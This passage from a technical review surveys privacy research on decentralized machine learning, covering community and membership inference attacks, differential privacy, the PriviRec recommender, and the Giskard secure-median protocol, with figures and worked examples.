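Keeping the user embedding on the user's device made little difference against one gossip attacker, or helped the attacker. The 2023 results were more mixed. The attack's accuracy on MovieLens fell from 12.8% to 7.4% when nodes met at random, but on Foursquare it rose from 6.8% to 8.6% when nodes chose neighbors by PEPPER's method. Belal and colleagues attribute such increases to the quality of the recommendations. Keeping the embedding on the device can make a model more personal, and a model that fits its user better also reveals more about them.

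According to the abstract of the 2025 version, Share less offers a better trade-off between privacy and utility, "especially in GL" (gossip learning). The results support this for colluding attackers but not for a single attacker, who had little success even without Share less. In the 2023 tests, Share less lowered the hit ratio by an average of 8.6% in federated learning and 2.4% in gossip learning with random neighbors. The largest drop, about 25%, was in federated learning.

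Differential privacy, the alternative in that comparison, reduced recommendation quality far more. In federated learning on MovieLens, a privacy budget of ε = 100 divided the hit ratio by 2.9, even though a budget that large guarantees almost no privacy. In gossip learning, ε = 1,000 divided the hit ratio by 2.4, to 30%, and lowered the attack's accuracy only from 12.8% to 11.2%. Belal and colleagues attribute the loss in quality to differential privacy's requirement to protect against every conceivable attacker, including unrealistic ones.

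Differential privacy of this kind also fits the threat poorly. It limits what an attacker can learn from one record, but an interest shows up across many. A MovieLens user has about 106 ratings on average, so a privacy budget of 1 per rating allows a total of about 106 for the whole history. Protecting people's interests would require limiting the influence of each user's entire history, which would take even more noise.

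The team didn't test secure aggregation, which would hide individual models from a federated server. They cited research showing that participants' data can still leak despite it, and that an attacker can sometimes recover the individual models. Secure aggregation would also be hard to combine with PEPPER, where each node needs access to its neighbors' individual models to choose between them.

### PriviRec: hiding each person's contribution

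Maouche and Ben Mokhtar did use secure aggregation for a different kind of recommender in *PriviRec* (2025), which they presented with Julien Nicolas, César Sabater and Mark Coates at the CIKM conference in Seoul. An earlier preprint, *Secure Federated Graph-Filtering for Recommender Systems* (2025), describes the method in detail.

PriviRec doesn't train a separate model for each user. It computes a table of similarities between items, and each user combines this table with their own history to get recommendations. To build it, a user with d items in their history adds 1/d to the entry for every pair of those items. Someone who has seen films A, B and C adds one third to the entries for A and B, A and C, and B and C. (They also add one third for each film paired with itself.) Secure aggregation sums everyone's tables without revealing any of them, and the server then rescales the total so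 that popular items don't dominate. In symbols,

P = V^(−1/2) · (Σ R_uᵀR_u / d_u) · V^(−1/2),

where R_u is user u's history as a row of zeros and ones, d_u is the number of items in it, and the diagonal matrix V holds the number of users for each item. The users compute V by secure aggregation too.

The second component is a low-pass filter, which keeps the broad patterns of taste in the data and removes noise. PriviRec finds these patterns with the randomized power method. The server sends out a random matrix, each user multiplies it by their own data, and secure aggregation adds up the results. The server makes the columns of the sum perpendicular and of unit length, sends them back, and repeats. Each multiplication strengthens the dominant patterns relative to the others. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, three multiplications make it 64 times as strong, so a few rounds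 are enough.

The server never receives a separate model from each user, so it has no individual models to rank, and the community inference attack can't work in its usual form. Recommendation quality hardly changes. It was measured with NDCG, which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list. The best recommender in the tests scored 0.1597 on Gowalla with centralized data and 0.1595 with PriviRec. The Gowalla data in these tests cover 29,858 users and 40,981 places, far more than in the attack experiments.

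The main drawback is the amount of data users must send. The table has an entry for every pair of items, so each Gowalla user must send about 1,679 million numbers, or 6.7 GB at four bytes each. A variant called PriviRec-k sends only a compressed approximation, built from the strongest 2,000 or so patterns, and its recommendation quality on Gowalla is similar. This reduces the total to 246 million numbers, or about 1 GB, which is still a lot for a phone. The team estimates that federated versions of a common type of graph neural network need 4,534 million.

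Nicolas and colleagues assume that the same users take part throughout. If one user dropped out between two otherwise identical sums, the server could subtract one sum from the other and recover that user's contribution.

The finished table can reveal a user's history through rare items, although the team argues that it describes items and reveals nothing about users. If only one user has ever visited a certain clinic, the nonzero entries in the clinic's row are exactly the other places this user has visited. Anyone who knows who went to the clinic could learn the rest of that person's history from the row. PriviRec-k would blur such a row, but without a formal limit on what the row still reveals. The team lists differential privacy as future work.

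### Adding noise to the power method

The same five researchers had already developed a differentially private version of the power method in *Differentially private and decentralized randomized power method* (2024). Before secure aggregation, each of the s users adds Gaussian noise to their contribution with 1/s of the variance that the privacy guarantee requires, so the noise in the sum has the full variance. If users instead sent their contributions openly, each would have to add noise with the full variance, and the noise in the sum would have s times that variance.

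The team also showed that earlier researchers had added more noise than necessary. The noise has to mask the largest change one record can make to the result. Earlier bounds on this change grew with the square root of p, the number of patterns, while the new one doesn't. For MovieLens with p = 32, the old bound is about 6.7 and the new one is 1.

In tests with 32 patterns, the filtered data differed from the exact result by about 10% at budgets of ε = 5 to 10 on EachMovie, another film dataset, and at about ε = 20 on MovieLens. Earlier decentralized methods needed a budget of at least 1,000 for a similar error. Even so, budgets of 5 or more guarantee little privacy, and the guarantee covers only a single interaction between a user and an item. As with PriviRec, it also depends on nobody dropping out.

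The PriviRec preprint cites PEPPER and gives data leaks and the concentration of personal data in a few companies as reasons for the work. In the power method paper, Nicolas and colleagues cite work by Jonas Geiping and others on reconstructing images from gradients as evidence that decentralization doesn't guarantee privacy. Neither paper cites the community inference attack, so it would be wrong to call them responses to it.

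## 2024–2026: membership inference when there is no central server

Researchers disagree about whether removing the server from collaborative training protects people's data. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) argued that it doesn't. They compared federated learning with decentralized training on fixed graphs and found that curious nodes inferred membership more accurately than curious federated clients. They concluded that decentralization can make any participant as powerful an attacker as a federated server.

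Part of the explanation is that a node's model mostly reflects nearby nodes, so it blends fewer people's data. Pasquini and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of nodes. Repeated averaging cuts the weight of the fifth node's update to 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/54 by the time it reaches the first node, whereas a federated server weights all updates equally. A curious node also receives several models per round and can compare them to isolate one neighbor's contribution. Extra connections improve the blending but give the attacker more models to compare. According to Pasquini and colleagues, only a network in which every node connects to every other could match the privacy of federated learning, and it would need so much communication that decentralization would lose its practical advantages.

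Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*. They found that decentralized training generally protects privacy better when there is no fully trusted server, and they attributed earlier results to limited assumptions about graphs and attacks. The two teams were partly answering different questions. Removing the server only adds potential attackers if clients trust it, but if they don't, it takes away the only party that sees every update.

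El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, showed that an honest-but-curious node can use the few models it receives to reconstruct data from nodes it never communicates with. The attacker must know the graph and the averaging weights, and treats each message as an equation. Suppose three nodes in a row hold the private numbers 2, 5 and 11, and the attacker holds the 2. The middle node first sends its own number, 5. After one round of averaging, it sends 6, the mean of the three numbers. The attacker multiplies 6 by three and subtracts 2 and 5, which leaves 11.

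Real training is harder to attack because gradients change every round, and each change adds an unknown. El Mrini and colleagues addressed this by assuming that a node's successive gradients are similar. They then used existing methods to reconstruct data from the recovered gradients. Secure aggregation among neighbors doesn't rule out the attack, since the attacker still receives one usable equation per round.

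### Measuring leakage in a changing network

These studies focused on fixed graphs and nodes that exchange models synchronously. Ousmane Touat, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues in Lyon instead studied gossip learning in which nodes work at their own pace and can change neighbors. They released *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at the Middleware conference in 2025. *Defending with Dynamicity* (2023), a report from the Swiss university EPFL, had already proposed using randomness to defend against membership inference and gradient inversion. The Lyon team's main contribution was to link membership leakage to how thoroughly the nodes' models mix.

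The team used an existing membership attack based on modified prediction entropy, a measure that Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal had developed. The attacker runs a record through a node's model and computes

score = −(1 − p_y) · ln p_y − Σ p_c · ln(1 − p_c), summed over the wrong classes c,

where p_y is the probability that the model gives the true label and p_c the probability it gives each wrong class. A low score means that the model is confident and right, which is more common for records it trained on. With two classes, a probability of 0.95 on the true label gives a score of about 0.005, and 0.6 gives about 0.41. If the threshold is 0.1, the attacker calls the first record a member and the second a non-member.

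Ordinary entropy measures only confidence, so it can't distinguish a model that gives the true label a probability of 0.95 from one that gives it 0.05. The modified score for a probability of 0.05 is about 5.7, which correctly counts as strong evidence against membership.

The attacker in these experiments is much better informed than a real neighbor. The team attacked every node's model in every round and averaged the results, whereas a single gossip node in the group's community inference tests received models from fewer than half of the people it was looking for. The team also chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the victim's own members and non-members, which a real attacker couldn't do without already knowing which records were members. The results are therefore a worst case for this type of attack, but an attack that combined several rounds or trained shadow models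 might reveal more.

### Two ways to mix models more

In the basic gossip protocol, a node merges each model as it arrives. The team proposed an alternative, Send-All-Merge-Once, in which a node sends its model to all its neighbors, stores the models it receives, and then averages them all in one step before training again.

The other change was to the graph. In the dynamic version, nodes swap places and take over each other's neighbors. Every node keeps the same number of connections, but its model soon reaches parts of the network that it would otherwise have reached only through a long chain of nodes.

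The team simulated 150 nodes for CIFAR-10, a set of images in 10 classes; Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures; and Purchase-100, a table of customers' purchases. They simulated 60 nodes for CIFAR-100, whose images are similar to CIFAR-10's. Each node had little data, which makes memorization easier. For example, dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 150 nodes leaves at most 333 for each.

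The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result across the four datasets, with the attack measured when the models were most accurate.

| Setup | Neighbors per node | Model's test accuracy | Attack accuracy | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gossip | 5 | 29.9–82.6% | 63.5–94.1% | 3.7–15.7% |
| Send-All-Merge-Once | 5 | 35.4–88.4% | 62.7–92.9% | 3.7–16.1% |
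| Fixed graph | 2 | 15.8–76.4% | 72.0–98.8% | 2.0–91.8% |
| Changing graph | 2 | 30.4–80.9% | 67.0–94.6% | 2.0–20.3% |

Send-All-Merge-Once mostly produced better models. It lowered attack accuracy by only about one percentage point at either end of the range, but the highest true positive rate rose slightly. The team fairly describes this as a better trade-off between privacy and utility, though privacy alone improved very little.

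Changing the graph had a larger effect. The worst true positive rate fell from 91.8% to 20.3%, although the attack's accuracy remained far above the 50% of random guessing. On the fixed graph, therefore, the attack identified almost all the members of at least one dataset, with very few false positives.

Changing neighbors has a drawback that these figures don't measure. El Mrini and colleagues point out that a curious node may meet more direct neighbors in a changing graph and reconstruct more people's data. On a fixed graph with two neighbors per node, an attacker receives models from only two people. If the neighbors were redrawn at random in each of 250 rounds, the attacker would meet about 144 of the other 149 nodes. The Lyon team measured how much the average model leaks, so a changing graph looks safer in their results even though each attacker receives models from many more people.

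More neighbors also helped. On CIFAR-10, a changing graph with 10 neighbors per node did about as well as a fixed graph with 25, while each node sent 2.5 times fewer models. This weakens the claim that good privacy requires every node to connect to every other node. But it doesn't settle the argument with Pasquini and colleagues, because none of the Lyon team's experiments included a comparison with federated learning.

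### Planted records, uneven data and early overfitting

To test the most exposed cases, the team also planted records that were especially easy to memorize. They mislabeled 600 training examples in each image dataset and 1,500 in Purchase-100, and spread them evenly over the nodes. A model can't learn a wrong label from the general pattern in the data, so if it predicts that label, it has probably memorized the record.

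The attack found up to 100% of the planted, deliberately mislabeled records at a 1% false positive rate. A changing graph greatly reduced the share found on Purchase-100 but made only a marginal difference on most datasets. Few real records are as distinctive as the planted ones, but the record of a patient with a rare combination of symptoms could be nearly so. Mixing models seems to protect typical people better than unusual ones.

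When the team gave the nodes very different mixes of classes on Purchase-100, the best test accuracy dropped from 77.4% to 52.4% and the attack became more accurate throughout training. A changing graph reduced the leakage but never fully made up for the uneven data. The results for evenly divided data are therefore probably too optimistic for real use.

The team had expected leakage to follow the generalization error, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. It did on CIFAR-10, but on Purchase-100, models with the same gap could leak very different amounts, depending on their training history. The gap usually peaked early in training, and models that overfitted at that point stayed vulnerable even after the gap had shrunk. The team recommends preventing early overfitting by adjusting the learning rate or using regularization, which discourages a model from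 fitting individual records too closely. The evidence for this is only a correlation, since the team didn't test whether preventing the early peak would prevent the later leakage.

They tested differential privacy on Purchase-100, with each node applying it during its own training. This weakened both the attack and the model, especially at budgets below ε = 25. A changing graph with ε = 50 gave a more accurate model and a less accurate attack than a fixed graph with ε = 25. Neither budget provides a useful formal guarantee, so the experiment's measurements are the only evidence of a benefit.

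### Why changing neighbors speeds up mixing

The team explained these results with a simplified model in which all nodes average at the same time and nobody trains. A node with k neighbors replaces its model with the average of k + 1 models, its own and theirs. The matrix W contains these averaging weights, so one round turns the list of models θ into Wθ. If θ̄ is the average of all the models, then

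‖Wθ − θ̄‖ ≤ λ₂ · ‖θ − θ̄‖,

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of W. After each round, the models' distance from the overall average is at most λ₂ times what it was before. A value near 1 means that differences between nodes can persist for a long time, and a value of 0 means that they disappear at once.

On a fixed ring of 150 nodes, λ₂ = (1 + 2 cos(2π/150)) / 3, or about 0.9994, so halving the distance can take about 1,185 rounds in the worst case. Training in the experiments lasted only 250 to 500 rounds. In a complete graph, λ₂ is 0 and one round is enough. A typical random graph with five neighbors per node has a λ₂ of roughly 0.83 and takes about four rounds. Having two fixed neighbors is therefore an extreme case, which helps explain why changing the graph mattered less when nodes had more neighbors.

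A reshuffled ring is still a ring, so λ₂ for any single round stays the same. The improvement comes from the sequence of rounds, because one arrangement quickly smooths out differences that another would smooth out slowly. The team therefore simulated many rounds, multiplied their matrices together and measured λ₂ for the product. This value fell much faster for changing graphs than for fixed ones.

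If the 150 nodes are placed around the ring in a completely random order every round, the squared distance from the average falls, on average, to 49/149 (about 33%) of its previous value each round. The distance then halves in fewer than two rounds, compared with up to 1,185 on the fixed ring.

The analysis omits local training, so it can't predict how well an attack will work. Between exchanges, a real node trains on its own records again and restores some of the information that averaging had diluted, so even perfect mixing in one round wouldn't hide what the node learned in the next.

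### Giskard: hiding the models and limiting sabotage

Mixing leaves each node's model visible to its neighbors. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that hides individual models from everyone and limits the damage from malicious nodes. Ordinary secure aggregation also hides the models, but it computes an average, which an attacker can shift as far as they like with one extreme value.

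Giskard instead computes an approximate median of each model parameter. If four honest nodes hold 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and a malicious node submits 1,000, the average is about 200 but the median is 0.3.

Finding a median usually means sorting the values, which is expensive when they must stay secret. Giskard searches for it by counting:

1. The protocol announces a value in the middle of the permitted range.
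2. Each node answers 1 if its own parameter is at or below that value and 0 if it is above.
3. If at least half of the answers are 1, the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the upper half.

Ten steps narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original width. A malicious node can send a false answer, but the protocol checks that every answer is 0 or 1, so each malicious node changes the count by at most one.

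To keep the answers secret, a node splits each one into shares and distributes them among a small, randomly chosen committee. A single share reveals nothing, but the committee members can add the shares they hold to get shares of the total. Committees pass these new shares up a tree to a root committee, which adds random noise for differential privacy and reveals only the noisy count. Adding the noise at this stage leaves the nodes' own updates exact. If each node added noise to its own update, honest updates would differ more and malicious ones would be harder to counter.

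The security proof assumes that fewer than a quarter of all nodes are malicious, that the attacker chooses them before the protocol starts, and that fewer than a quarter of the nodes in each randomly drawn committee are malicious. Larger committees make the last assumption less likely to fail but increase the protocol's overhead.

Touat and colleagues tested the counting median in June 2026 with 100 nodes, 25 of them malicious, under four kinds of sabotage. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the resulting model's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of that of models using other robust methods. On CIFAR-10 the gap reached 2.7 points. The tests used no encryption and predate the differential privacy that the team added in the October version, so they don't measure how much the noise reduces accuracy.

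That cost depends heavily on the size of the model, because the noise must cover every count for every parameter in every round. For a model with 124,000 parameters, as in the group's CIFAR-10 gossip experiments, trained for 250 rounds with ten counts per parameter and a total budget of about ε = 8, the paper's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 12,000 nodes per count. This error is small among a million nodes, but it would make the counts meaningless among 150. The guarantee is stronger than usual, though, because it covers everything a node contributes rather than just one record.

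Communication is the bigger obstacle. The June version estimates the traffic for the busiest node when 10% of nodes are malicious. Computing the median of a single parameter takes 8.5 GB with 1,000 nodes and 77 GB with a million. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so one round of training the 124,000-parameter model with 1,000 nodes would take about a million gigabytes.

Giskard still scales much better than the alternatives. With a million nodes, 5% of them malicious, its busiest node handles 3.5 GB per parameter, compared with 6.2 TB when one committee does all the work. The October version reports a nearly thousandfold reduction. Giskard generates more total traffic than a single committee would, but spreads it over all the nodes.

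The October version cites the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues and by El Mrini and colleagues, but not the group's own membership study, so that study isn't a stated motive for Giskard. Touat and colleagues didn't run a membership attack against the protocol either.
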